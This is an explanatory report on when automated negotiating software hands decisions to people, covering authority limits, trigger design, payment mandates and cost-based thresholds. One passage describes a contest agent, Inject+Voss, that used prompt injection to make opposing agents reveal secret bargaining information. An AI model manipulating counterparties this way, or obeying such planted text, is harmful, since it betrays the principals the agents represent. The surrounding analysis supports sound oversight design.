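# When Automated Negotiators Should Hand Decisions to People: Escalation Triggers and Thresholds

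## What does it mean for an automated negotiator to hand a decision to a person?

An automated negotiator is software that makes, answers or accepts offers on someone's behalf. Escalation is when it stops and passes a decision to a person. Suppose a company needs a year's maintenance for its packaging machines. Its software is allowed to agree to a price of up to $60,000, and the supplier asks for $62,000. The company is the principal, the party the software acts for. The supplier is the counterparty, and it might negotiate through a sales manager typing into a chat window or through its own software. The $60,000 is the authority limit, the boundary of what the company's software may agree to without approval.

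The authority limit is different from the reservation price, which is the worst price a party would accept rather than go without a deal. Suppose a rival contractor has quoted the company $65,000 for the same work. The company's reservation price is then $65,000, since any lower price is better than walking away. Suppose also that the supplier would lose money below $58,000. The range of possible agreement is then $58,000 to $65,000, because any price in it leaves neither side worse off than no deal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, call a deal individually rational if v(deal) ≥ v(no deal) for every party, where v is the value a party puts on an outcome. The supplier's offer of $62,000 meets this condition, but the software has no authority to accept it.

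At this point the software can break off, make a counteroffer at or below $60,000, or escalate. If it breaks off, the company buys from the rival for $3,000 more. A counteroffer costs almost nothing and may well work, because the supplier would go as low as $58,000, though the company does not know that. Escalating sends the quote to a reviewer, the person who decides the case. The reviewer can approve the quote, refuse it, send the software back with a higher limit, or take over the talks. The trigger is the event that causes the escalation, here a quote above the authority limit, and the threshold is the value at which the trigger fires, here $60,000. A reviewer who immediately approves $62,000 saves the company $3,000 against the rival's quote but may still have paid $4,000 more than the supplier would have taken.

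The rule can go wrong in both directions. If $62,000 was only an opening quote and one counteroffer would have brought it down, the reviewer has spent time on a needless escalation, a case the software could have handled. Suppose instead that the supplier drops to $59,500 but adds a clause that lets it raise the price halfway through the year. The price is under the limit, so the trigger never fires and the software accepts. This is a missed escalation, a case that should have gone to a person. Even escalating a case does not guarantee a good decision, because the reviewer may approve the software's recommendation when they should have questioned it, which is called over-reliance.

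A threshold can be a confidence level instead of a price. The company could tell the software to escalate whenever it is less than 80% confident that it has understood a clause. This rule depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When the software is 80% confident in its readings, about 80% of them should be right. If only half are right, the software will fail to escalate many clauses it has misread.

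People who study disputes use "escalation" to mean the worsening of a conflict, as when a late payment leads to a threat and the threat to a lawsuit. This conflict escalation is separate from handing a decision to a person. A supplier that threatens to stop deliveries has worsened the conflict even if nobody at the buyer hears of it, and software can refer a friendly offer to a manager because the sum is large. The two are still related, because a threat is an obvious candidate for a trigger to hand over the decision.

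### Before, during or after the commitment

Oversight arrangements differ mainly in when the person comes in, relative to the moment the software commits its principal.

When software needs approval before each commitment, it prepares the deal and a person concludes it. OpenAI's payment system for its agents works this way. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. At the Danish shipping company Maersk, software bargains with suppliers and a human expert approves the final agreement, according to Revilla and Saenz (2025) in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. Approval suits fixed-price purchases, which a shopper can decline without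 losing anything, better than it suits bargaining. A manager who declines a negotiated deal cannot take back the concessions the software made on the way to it. If the software has already offered $60,000, the supplier now knows that the company was willing to discuss that amount.

A person watching a negotiation can, in principle, step in before the automated negotiator makes a bad concession. That person must follow the exchange as it happens and be able to stop it. The exchange must also be slow enough to follow, but the chatbots that companies use with suppliers can run 2,000 negotiations at once, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. Maersk and Walmart have shown live automated auctions on big screens, though mainly to win over doubtful colleagues.

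In review after the fact, the software commits and a person checks later. Walmart's Agent Profiles, announced in October 2026, make this checking easier for shoppers. A customer registers each AI assistant as a separate profile, the assistant's purchases appear apart from the customer's own, and the customer can delete the profile at any time, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Later review may be enough for groceries, but a year-long contract is harder to reverse.

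Under an escalation threshold, a person must approve deals above a set limit before the software commits to them. If the limit is zero, a person approves every deal, and if there is no limit or other trigger, people can only review deals afterwards. Walmart's customers can set the limit themselves, either approving every purchase or letting the agent buy alone up to a cap such as $50, $100 or $200. A designer also has to specify what the software does at the limit, because a cap does not by itself produce an escalation. Software that has filled a $210 basket under a $200 cap might ask the customer, drop an item without saying so, or give up, and only asking the customer hands the decision to a person.

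Revilla and Saenz instead sort company systems by how much of the bargaining the software does. In the assisted stage, it drafts and flags but sends nothing to the other side. For example, one utility company's software spots a chance to renew a contract early and writes the renewal, but staff send it. In the semi-autonomous stage, the software can accept pre-approved clauses or move prices within set limits, while people make the critical decisions. Fully autonomous systems negotiate from end to end "within guardrails". Thresholds matter most in the semi-autonomous stage, where software and people both make binding choices and something has to determine which of them handles each case. But a fully autonomous system also has limits, and someone has to decide what it does when it reaches them.

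### Why a contested exchange is different

The hard cases in an automated negotiation come from someone with a stake in the result. Software that sorts invoices or spots cracked bottles on a production line also has hard cases, but like most automated systems, it judges things that cannot respond or try to influence its decision.

The counterparty writes the messages, picks the documents and decides when to send them, so it supplies much of the evidence the software uses to decide whether to ask for help. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a contest, led by MIT researchers, of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the stronger entrants, an agent called Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model mistakes for an instruction. Its opponents then disclosed bargaining information that they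 were supposed to keep secret. If the maintenance buyer's software revealed the rival's $65,000 quote this way, the supplier could hold out for a price just under it, possibly without sending any single message that looked alarming.

The counterparty also has information it will not share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports an experiment with nine language models and 9,840 negotiations. A buyer that knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller that did not. The prompts included the payoff formulas, so the agents could calculate what a contract was worth to them. The weakest group of models nevertheless accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. These results weaken the case for having a person recheck a strong model's arithmetic when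 a formula gives the contract's value. Real contracts seldom come with such a formula, and the clause about mid-year price rises is harmful precisely because nobody has estimated its cost.

When the software makes a mistake, the other side often gains from it. A customer whose invoice goes astray will complain, but a supplier that was paid $4,000 too much has no reason to report it. Waiting for complaints, the usual way to discover missed cases, therefore works badly here. Past results are also a weaker guide than they look, because they depend on who the other negotiator was. When Liang and Xu had the strongest models from different providers negotiate with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles shifted the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points.

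An automated negotiator's commitments can also be hard to reverse. A clerk can refile an invoice, but a counterparty may insist on an accepted offer, although whom an automated deal legally binds is a complicated question. Some buyers also rule out further bargaining. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Maersk, Walmart and the Scottish baker Walker's Shortbread have a rule that the supplier that wins an automated negotiation gets the business. Without this rule, suppliers would suspect that the buyer was using the negotiation to press its current supplier for better terms. But the rule leaves a reviewer who finds a flaw afterwards little room to act on it.

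The technical layer between agents does not catch bad deals either. Agent2Agent, a standard that Google announced in 2025 and that more than 150 organisations have adopted, lets one party's agent find another's, delegate work to it and negotiate with it. It specifies how messages travel but, as Albayaydh and Zhao point out, does not guarantee that the resulting deal is efficient or even that it leaves both parties better off than no deal would. Any such check has to come from the principal's own side or from an added layer.

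### Where automated negotiators are at work

Purchasing departments were the first to use automated negotiators, mostly with small suppliers whose contracts had never justified a buyer's time. Walmart began by using a chatbot to renegotiate such contracts in one country, then extended it to mid-sized suppliers and more countries, with average savings of 7% to 10%. Maersk uses one mainly for inland transport, where there is too little traffic to justify an auction. These figures come from an MIT Sloan Management Review account based on three years of research at dozens of organisations, up to 2023. The same account gives broader totals of $1 billion of annual spending at Maersk, with savings of 7% to 8% over manual negotiation, and more than $7 billion at Walmart International, with a gain of 5% or more. Both totals include electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against one another without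 negotiating in words, so they overstate how much bargaining software does. Staff at both companies could also keep unsuitable deals out of the automated channel, which tilts the comparison with manual negotiation in the software's favour.

People make many of the decisions in these systems before the negotiation begins. Managers and buyers choose which suppliers to approach and define the acceptable trade-offs, such as earlier payment in return for a discount or 60 days' notice of termination in place of a harsher clause. Then "the buyer steps out of the process", and the chatbot presents options to a human representative of the supplier. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the results deterministic and says this removes the possibility of surprises. Software that can only choose from options people have approved does have less to escalate. Liang and Xu describe the agents that Walmart now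 uses for small contracts as language-model agents, and a language model that writes its own offers could still produce surprises unless something else restricts it to the approved options.

Companies differ in how much they leave to the software. Revilla and Saenz place Walmart in the fully autonomous stage because its system agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. In their account of Maersk, an expert signs off at the end. This doesn't quite fit the picture of a buyer who is no longer involved, most likely because Maersk handles different purchases differently. Revilla and Saenz class Vodafone as semi-autonomous for maintenance and operations contracts, and credit it with "significant savings" but give no figure. The trade press is not much more precise about Vodafone. TelcoTitans' *Smart shopping* reports the purchasing arm's suggestion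 that an automated platform could eventually handle sourcing for a quarter of its spending, and TelcoTitans' *Vodafone puts AI-powered procurement engine on the road to autonomous buying* describes the company as still moving toward that goal.

Consumers adopted agents later, but more quickly. The Straits Times reports that Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, has passed 10 million downloads, and that in October Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which works across a user's connected apps and buys online with the user's approval. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents. *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for. These agents mostly pay the posted price, so they are buyers more than negotiators. They are relevant here because they already commit their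 users' money, and because the approval step may not last, since OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to Steele. Some consumer software does negotiate. FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, and in Anthropic's Project Deal, employees' agents traded personal belongings with no person approving each sale.

### How little anyone has measured

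None of these accounts reports how often the software passed a case to a person, how often it should have, or what the person then did. The companies report savings, and the experiments mostly leave out the hand-off, sometimes on purpose. Liang and Xu excluded escalation protocols and human sign-off to see how the models bargain unaided. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a simulation of agents negotiating with each other in consumer markets, leaves evaluation with people in the loop to future work and says its simulation may still differ from real bargaining. In the three experiments of *Brave new procurement deals*, students and professional negotiators played suppliers against a chatbot buyer. A competitive chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms, while a collaborative one earned more trust. Those results are useful for deciding how a principal should instruct its software,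 but much less so for deciding when the software should stop and hand the decision to a person.

There is therefore little direct evidence on escalation in live negotiations. Researchers know more about other kinds of automated decisions, including when software should defer to people and how well people then decide. The sections below draw on that work where researchers haven't studied bargaining, and name the setting each time. Applying it to negotiation takes some care, because in many of those settings nobody on the other side was trying to get past the check.

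## What events make an automated negotiator stop and ask?

The maintenance buyer in the previous section had one trigger, a price above $60,000, which caught the $62,000 quote but missed the $59,500 quote with the harmful clause. Catching both takes more than one trigger. The hard part of building a trigger is usually detecting the event. Ordinary code can detect some events by comparing two numbers, but others depend on what somebody meant by a sentence, so a language model has to judge them, and it can judge wrongly.

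| Trigger | What the system must detect | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms outside authority | A price, quantity, date or clause beyond the authority limit | Code, if the terms arrive as separate fields; otherwise a model must extract them first |
| Binding language | A draft message that would commit the principal | A phrase list for stock wording, a model for the rest |
| Missing information | Required facts that the counterparty has not yet supplied | A model extracts the facts and code counts them |
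| Stalled talks | Several rounds without progress, or no reply by a deadline | Code |
| Low confidence | Confidence below the threshold | A model produces the number and code compares it |
| Suspected manipulation | Planted instructions, false urgency, fishing for confidential facts | Mostly a model |
| Legal or novel matter | A regulated subject, or wording that departs from the approved contract | Code finds the departure; a model or a person judges whether it matters |
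| Request for a human | The counterparty asks to deal with a person | Code for a button, a model for free text |

Companies set limits on what staff could approve long before they had software agents. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) divides such a rule into a measure, a limit and an escalation path, which names who receives the request and what happens if nobody answers. The measure causes more trouble than the limit. Suppose the limit is $60,000 and the maintenance supplier offers to do the work for "5,200 a month". That comes to $62,400 a year, but code that compares 5,200 with 60,000 won't escalate the offer. The supplier could also split the job into two contracts of $31,000, and only a limit on the cumulative total would trigger escalation.

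Software can easily catch the mid-year price rise by comparing the supplier's draft with the approved contract and flagging every difference, without estimating what the new clause would cost. It will also flag harmless rewording, so a company that escalates every difference will escalate many needlessly. Requests for a human are different because even when the software detects them correctly, the company may not want to grant every one. A supplier may ask for a manager only in the hope of getting a softer negotiator.

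A trigger can be an instruction to the model, which works only if the model detects the event and then stops, or it can be enforced by a separate program that inspects each action before it takes effect. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual proposal still in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, assigns this inspection to a controller that neither the agent nor the application can switch off. It defines ten classes of trigger. In one, the agent reports that it is unsure. Others, such as an exhausted budget or a conflict between two countries' laws, don't depend on the agent's own report.

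Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly recommends enforcing the rules at a gateway outside the agent and sorting actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeps an operator informed while taking medium-risk ones, and asks before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. Offers are hard to classify this way because a carefully worded offer of $60,000 binds nobody, but the supplier will still know the figure if the company withdraws it.

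### How GAIA decides when to escalate

*GAIA* (General Agency Interaction Architecture; Zhao and Li, 2025) specifies a full set of triggers for negotiations between businesses. In its opening scenario, a manufacturer's software talks to 20 suppliers at once. The software may ask questions, summarise options and draft non-binding proposals, but a person must approve any agreement on price, volume or exclusivity.

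Each negotiation moves through a series of states. After START, the software asks one multiple-choice question about the counterparty's main constraint, a step called Single-Turn Constraint Clarification. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain, H(before) − H(after), where H is its uncertainty about the counterparty. If three budget bands are equally likely, asking which one applies gains log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, while a yes-or-no question gains at most 1 bit. The software then collects further facts in SCREEN, bargains in NEGOTIATE and sets out the terms in SUMMARIZE. The negotiation ends in AGREE, NO_DEAL, STALL or ESCALATE, and the software can move to ESCALATE from any earlier state.

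A gate between SCREEN and NEGOTIATE keeps the software from bargaining too early. It depends on a completeness index:

completeness index = facts known ÷ facts required

With four of six required facts, the index is 0.67, which is below the default gate of 0.7, so the software must ask at least one more question before it makes an offer. Zhao and Li want the gate because software that names a price before it knows the other side's constraints may start too high or too low. An extractor program reads the conversation and assigns a confidence to each fact it finds. A fact counts only if its confidence reaches a set level, usually between 0.7 and 0.9. By default, the software is ready to finalise a deal when the index reaches 0.85.

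Before sending any message, GAIA first checks the draft for binding language. If it finds some, it rewrites "we commit to" as something like "we're exploring" and marks the message as needing approval. Otherwise, it compares the terms with the authority limit and asks for approval if they exceed it. A draft that passes both checks goes to the counterparty.

Events in the conversation can also cause an escalation. Zhao and Li list four: terms at or near the authority limit, two or three rounds with no new information, negative sentiment, and suspected adversarial behaviour. They don't include a request for a human, which is surprising for software that talks to job candidates and suppliers.

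The paper's main example is a technology company hiring a senior developer. The hiring manager lets the software discuss pay between $80,000 and $100,000. The candidate answers the opening question by saying they need a sponsored work visa. Further questions establish a six-hour overlap with Pacific time, eight years of experience, Python and React skills, a January start, a permanent role and a desired salary of $90,000 to $110,000. By the paper's count, the software now has eight of the 11 required facts, which gives an index of 0.73 and opens the gate.

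The software drafts a proposal of $90,000 to $100,000, "subject to approval". It sends the proposal because the wording is tentative and the range is within the salary band. The candidate then asks for $105,000, which is $5,000 over the limit, so the software escalates to a person.

The notice to the manager describes the candidate and lists eight of 11 facts as confirmed, with references, interview availability and background check still missing. It states the conflict between $105,000 and the approved band, then gives the manager three options: counter at $100,000 and risk losing the candidate, seek executive approval for $105,000, or decline and lose two to four weeks on a new search. It ends with a request for a decision. The general specification for these notices also calls for the last three messages and any safety events, such as binding phrases the software detected.

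### Testing the design

The completeness index measures whether the counterparty has stated a fact, not whether the fact is true. In one of Zhao and Li's examples, a candidate writes "I'm a U.S. citizen" and the extractor records the fact with confidence 0.95, which is how sure it is that it read the message correctly. A candidate who lies about citizenship raises the index as much as one who tells the truth, and more than an honest candidate who isn't sure of their status. The paper mentions background checks and other verification tools, but uses them as a reason to lower the gate to 0.6. A safer rule would count important facts only after someone has verified them.

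Treating all facts alike causes another problem. For medical devices, Zhao and Li recommend a gate of 0.85 so that the software confirms regulatory compliance before it discusses prices. But with seven required facts, knowing any six gives a score of 0.857, so the gate opens even if compliance is the missing one. They offer a weighted index as an optional extension, which helps if the weight on compliance is large enough. Refusing to bargain until compliance is known would be more reliable.

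The index also depends on how the designer divides up the facts. The hiring dialogue covers seven topics (visa, time zone, experience, skills, start date, contract type and pay), so it yields eight facts only if one answer counts as two, such as Python and React. With seven of 11 facts, the index would be 0.64 and the software would have had to keep asking.

The trigger for stalled talks has a similar weakness. In one of the paper's examples, the software escalates after three rounds in which the index does not change. That makes sense during screening, but once the software knows every required fact, the index cannot rise further, so even three rounds of productive haggling over price would set off the trigger. A useful measure of progress in bargaining would have to count concessions as well as facts.

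Zhao and Li warn that a binding-language classifier trained on commitment phrases may miss paraphrases and trade terms. For example, "Send the first batch on Monday and invoice us" contains no stock phrase of agreement, but a supplier could reasonably treat it as an order. Zhao and Li don't specify how their own detector would avoid these misses.

The order of the two checks makes it more likely that an amount above the authority limit will be missed. When the procedure finds binding language, it returns the rewritten draft without comparing the amount with the limit. For example, it changes "We agree to $105,000" to "we're exploring $105,000" without warning the reviewer that the figure is too high. The message is still marked for approval, so a careful reviewer may notice. But elsewhere the paper treats rewriting as an alternative to escalation, and a developer who followed that reading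 would send the message without human review. Comparing the amount with the limit first would fix this.

When the software detects possible manipulation, it may ask the wrong party about it. GAIA uses a separate classifier to label the conversation, and if the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, the software asks a clarifying question instead of escalating. (This 0.7 is a confidence level, while the 0.7 gate is a share of facts.) In the paper's example, the classifier is 60% confident that the counterparty is adversarial, so the software questions that counterparty. This can be reasonable when the suspicion comes from clumsy phrasing, since asking a question is easy and escalating takes up a manager's time. But if the counterparty is adversarial, it gets another chance to give a reassuring answer, and the principal isn't told. The software could also notify the principal when it asks the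 question. Whether 0.7 is a sensible threshold depends on how much harm missed escalations do compared with needless ones, which the next section works out.

GAIA can also escalate too early. In the hiring example, the first option in the notice is to counter at $100,000, which the software already had authority to do. In another example, a contractor asks for $95 an hour when the band is $70 to $85. The software escalates, the manager tells it to counter at $85, which it could have done without asking, and the contractor accepts. A manager may want to hear early about an exceptional candidate, but a rule requiring one counteroffer before escalation would have avoided interrupting the manager in the contractor's case.

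A more expensive flaw is that the software reveals its limit. Its first proposal to the developer is for $100,000, the top of the band, before the developer has pushed for anything. For cases near the limit, Zhao and Li suggest telling the counterparty what it has requested, what range the principal has approved, and that the software can escalate. A maintenance supplier that would have accepted $58,000 has no reason to do so after hearing that the buyer may pay $60,000. The supplier also learns that asking for more might raise the limit.

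These are objections to a written design, and nobody has published evidence on how often the failures would occur. Zhao and Li call their evaluation section a "conceptual blueprint", and it contains no results. They propose measuring how often each trigger fires and how often the commitment detector errs, comparing gates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and running the system with the draft check turned off. They chose 0.7 as a starting value, and there is no evidence yet that it works better than 0.6 or 0.8.

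### Spending caps and signed authorisations

Payment systems have gone further than GAIA in putting limits into working code, but they cover fewer kinds of event. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign for it. Otherwise, they sign an open mandate in advance that sets limits such as a maximum price, and the agent later assembles a purchase and uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for that specific payment.

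AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example in which the user's open mandate allows payments of up to $200 to one shop and expires after an hour. The agent signs a $199 payment thirteen seconds after the user's authorisation. The companies handling the payment check the amount and the payee against the open mandate before any money moves.

A user can also restrict dates and payment methods, and can let the agent reuse a mandate. If the agent can reuse a mandate, a limit on each payment is not enough. With a cap of $100 and permission for twelve monthly payments, the agent could spend $1,200. Adding a total budget of $1,000 stops the eleventh $100 payment, because the system tracks what the agent has already spent. The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example has 100.50 in that field. A developer who misreads the unit could set a cap a hundred times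 too high or too low.

Unlike GAIA, AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the user approves a mandate must run without a language model, and mandates must be verified in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. An August article in Fortune (2026) argues for this approach, saying that someone has to check the user's rule "where the money moves". A ban on buying would then stop a purchase even if the agent had wider access to the account. The article adds that an agent should not be able to give another agent more authority than it has itself. AP2's current version does not cover delegation between agents.

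Under AP2, payment companies check the spending limits, but the merchant checks whether the basket meets the user's conditions. Because the merchant profits from the sale, that check is less independent than it looks. The signed records still give the user evidence in a later dispute. AP2 is better than GAIA at keeping the user's limit private, since the payment mandate goes to payment companies and the agent may disclose only what a check requires. However, one of those companies can be the merchant's own payment processor.

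When a check fails under AP2, the agent receives an error receipt. The verification rules don't require the agent to then ask the user, so this cap, like Walmart's, does not by itself cause an escalation.

The cap also doesn't test whether a deal is good. A $199 payment for a worthless item passes, just as the $59,500 maintenance contract did. Developers can add new kinds of constraint to AP2, but each needs a rule that code can evaluate. "No price rises during the contract" might work if the contract has a field for it, but "no unfair terms" would not.

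In advertising, one system refers purchases over a spending limit to a person. Rijo describes this system, the Ad Context Protocol, as an open standard for software that buys advertising from other software. Before each purchase, the buying agent submits its request to a separate governance agent, which returns "approved", "denied" or "conditions". In the documentation's example, the buying agent may spend $20,000 per transaction and proposes a $25,000 television purchase. The governance agent flags the excess, and a person approves the purchase on condition that the seller reports delivery weekly. Sellers have to run their own check, so the buyer cannot skip the step.

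For legal reasons, this protocol also requires human review of campaigns involving housing, lending, employment or pharmaceuticals, whatever their price. Relaxing that requirement takes a written reason, an approver's email address and an approval less than a day old. Code can enforce these rules with little need for judgement if somebody has put the campaign in the correct category.

Card networks and consumer agents mostly still ask about every purchase. Visa's scheme with OpenAI offers spending limits, required approval steps and lists of approved merchants, but Visa expects that at first most transactions will involve a notification asking the consumer to approve (Fortune, June 2026). Mastercard has announced agents that buy services for businesses, such as an advertising campaign for a coffee shop. That is closer to procurement, and a cap on the total would leave the agent a good deal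 of discretion over what to buy.

OpenAI's Dots, its always-on personal agents, pay through ChatGPT Wallet, so the user must approve every payment, which makes their payment threshold zero. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the wallet to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). The payment network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the limits OpenAI has in mind for later delegation cover spending, categories or time periods. AP2 already defines nearly the same limits.

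Users have more say over actions other than payments. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the company's workplace agents require approval by default for any action that changes something, though the person who builds the agent can alter this.

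Anthropic lets users of Claude's Chrome extension allow all actions on a website, but lists three exceptions that still need approval: downloading a file, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information. Purchases are not listed by name. Typing in a card number would presumably count as entering sensitive information, but a site that has already stored the card might not require it. None of the three exceptions obviously covers a chat message that accepts a seller's offer.

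xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* comes closer to what a negotiator needs. It advises users of Grok Bot, xAI's agent, to set explicit boundaries for purchases, sending messages and accepting legal terms. The user writes these boundaries into the request itself, so they work only if the model interprets and obeys them. For that reason they suit conditions that code cannot easily express, such as "don't discuss our other suppliers", better than they suit a spending cap.

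### What the reviewer needs to see

Someone reviewing a negotiation has more to decide than a shopper approving a fixed-price purchase, who needs only the items, the total and the card, which ChatGPT Wallet shows. xAI suggests showing the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact of a change. AWS asks for a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions. GAIA's notice includes the facts still missing and a set of options, both of which help a manager who has not followed the talks.

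None of these lists explicitly requires the principal's best alternative to the deal. In the maintenance example, a notice that the supplier wants $62,000 against a limit of $60,000 gives the manager little basis for a decision. The manager also needs to know that a rival has quoted $65,000, when that quote expires, and that the software has not yet made a counteroffer. Given these facts, the obvious first move is to send the software back to bargain. A manager who lacks them may refuse a price that beats the rival's or approve one that the supplier would have lowered.

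A reviewer who can only approve or refuse has no way to say "yes, if they drop the price-rise clause". The options Sato proposes include approving with constraints, redirecting the agent, deferring the decision and ending the task. In GAIA's examples, the software can also resume with new instructions, but the formal specification makes ESCALATE a final state with no route back to NEGOTIATE, so a developer would have to add one.

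Finally, the system needs a rule for when nobody answers. GAIA logs the case, notifies the principal and pauses. Its general inactivity timeout ends the talks as stalled and does not pass the case to anyone else. AWS recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. In a negotiation, the safe default is usually to make no commitment, but even that can cost money. If the $62,000 quote expires on Friday while the manager is away, the company buys from the rival and pays $3,000 more.

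## Where should the threshold for asking be set?

Asking uses up a reviewer's time, and not asking risks a bad deal. The right threshold depends on how these two costs compare. Suppose the company with the packaging machines also lets its software order spare parts. Reviewing an order takes c = $40 of a manager's time, and a wrong order loses the company L = $400. Let p be the probability that the software's decision to accept is right. If it accepts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the company pays c. The software should therefore ask when

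(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

The threshold here is 1 − 40/400 = 0.90. At 85% confidence, accepting has an expected loss of $60, so a $40 review is worth paying for. At 95% confidence, the expected loss is $20, which is less than the review costs.

This rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived it as the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* puts it in modern terms, the system should abstain when the expected loss from classifying exceeds the loss from abstaining.

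DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (*Act or Escalate?*, 2026) apply the rule to language-model agents and prove two theorems about it. One is that if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. Asking has the lower expected cost below that threshold and accepting does above it, so with any other threshold the agent would sometimes ask when it should accept, or accept when it should ask.

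The other theorem covers an agent whose confidence is always off by the same amount. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the expected cost rises as this bias grows in either direction. If the spare-parts software is overconfident by 5 points, it reports 0.90 when the true probability is 0.85. It then accepts every order with a true probability between 0.85 and 0.90, all of which it should have escalated. Each of these orders costs up to $20 more than a review would have, or about $10 more on average if they are spread evenly over the range. A bias of 10 points would let through twice as many orders at twice the average excess cost, so the total waste would be four times as large.

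The same arithmetic applies to GAIA's threshold of 0.7 for escalating suspected manipulation. That threshold makes sense if missing a manipulator costs no more than about 1.4 times as much as a review (1/0.7), or about $57 when a review costs $40. If a manipulated deal would lose $400, the software should escalate when it estimates a 10% chance of manipulation.

### What asking really costs

Asking takes the manager's time and can also lose the deal. Suppose there is a 10% risk that the supplier sells the parts to someone else while the manager decides, which would cost the company a $300 gain. That adds $30 to the cost of asking, so c rises to $70 and the threshold falls to 1 − 70/400 = 0.825. (This slightly overstates the cost, because losing a bad deal does no harm. Counting the lost gain only when the order is good gives 0.837.) The software therefore needs less confidence to accept an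 urgent offer alone, which gives suppliers a reason to set short deadlines.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If c is again $40 but the manager decides 5% of cases wrongly, at the same loss of $400, asking costs 40 + 0.05 × 400 = $60 on average, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. In general, the threshold is a − c/L, where a is the reviewer's accuracy.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, make this correction outside bargaining. Their software predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon, and can refer that day to an expert. They show that review improves accuracy only if the expert is right more often than the software on the referred days. The software was right on 93% of those days. In their simulation, a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered the system's overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%,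 while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers were equally reliable on every case. A real manager probably errs more on hard cases, so a company that measures its managers' accuracy on ordinary orders will overestimate how much they help.

Buying software can also refuse an offer without asking anyone. If refusing a good order forgoes a $300 gain, the expected cost of refusing is $300 × p, which is less than the $40 review when p is below 0.13. With a reliable reviewer, then, the software should accept above 0.90, refuse below 0.13 and ask in between. Leaning towards the safer answer can replace much of the review. In the river study, a fully automatic rule that did this cost 0.596 per day, where 1 is the price of one review, compared with 0.567 for Yu and colleagues' system, which sent 44% of days to an expert.

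### Why one cut-off does not suit every deal

The 0.90 threshold is right only for orders that could lose $400. When the software is 95% confident, a $40 review pays only if the possible loss exceeds 40/0.05 = $800. With the cost of review held at $40 and a reliable reviewer, the threshold varies a great deal:

| Possible loss | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| $50 | 0.20 |
| $100 | 0.60 |
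| $400 | 0.90 |
| $800 | 0.95 |
| $10,000 | 0.996 |

A company that used a 90% confidence threshold for every decision would review too few high-stakes decisions and too many low-stakes ones. At 95% confidence, its software would accept a contract that could lose $10,000, taking on an expected loss of $500 to save the $40 cost of a review. At 85% confidence, it would send the manager an order that could lose $100, spending $40 to avoid an expected loss of $15.

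Banks face the same problem with fraudulent transfers. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a separate threshold for each transfer, equal to the cost of investigating it divided by its amount. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and an investigation costs €10. Letting the transfer through has an expected loss of €100, so the bank should stop it even though it is probably legitimate. The threshold for this transfer is a 1% chance of fraud, and for a €50 transfer it would be 20%.

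A money cap is a crude version of this rule. It uses the price as a stand-in for the possible loss and treats the software as equally reliable on every deal. If 5% of deals are wrong and each wrong deal loses its whole price, a $40 review is worth its cost only on deals above $800, so the cap should be $800. With the same error rate and review cost, the maintenance buyer's $60,000 limit is right only if a bad $60,000 contract loses about $800, or 1.3% of its price. That might be a reasonable estimate of the loss from a slight overpayment, but not from a clause like the mid-year price rise.

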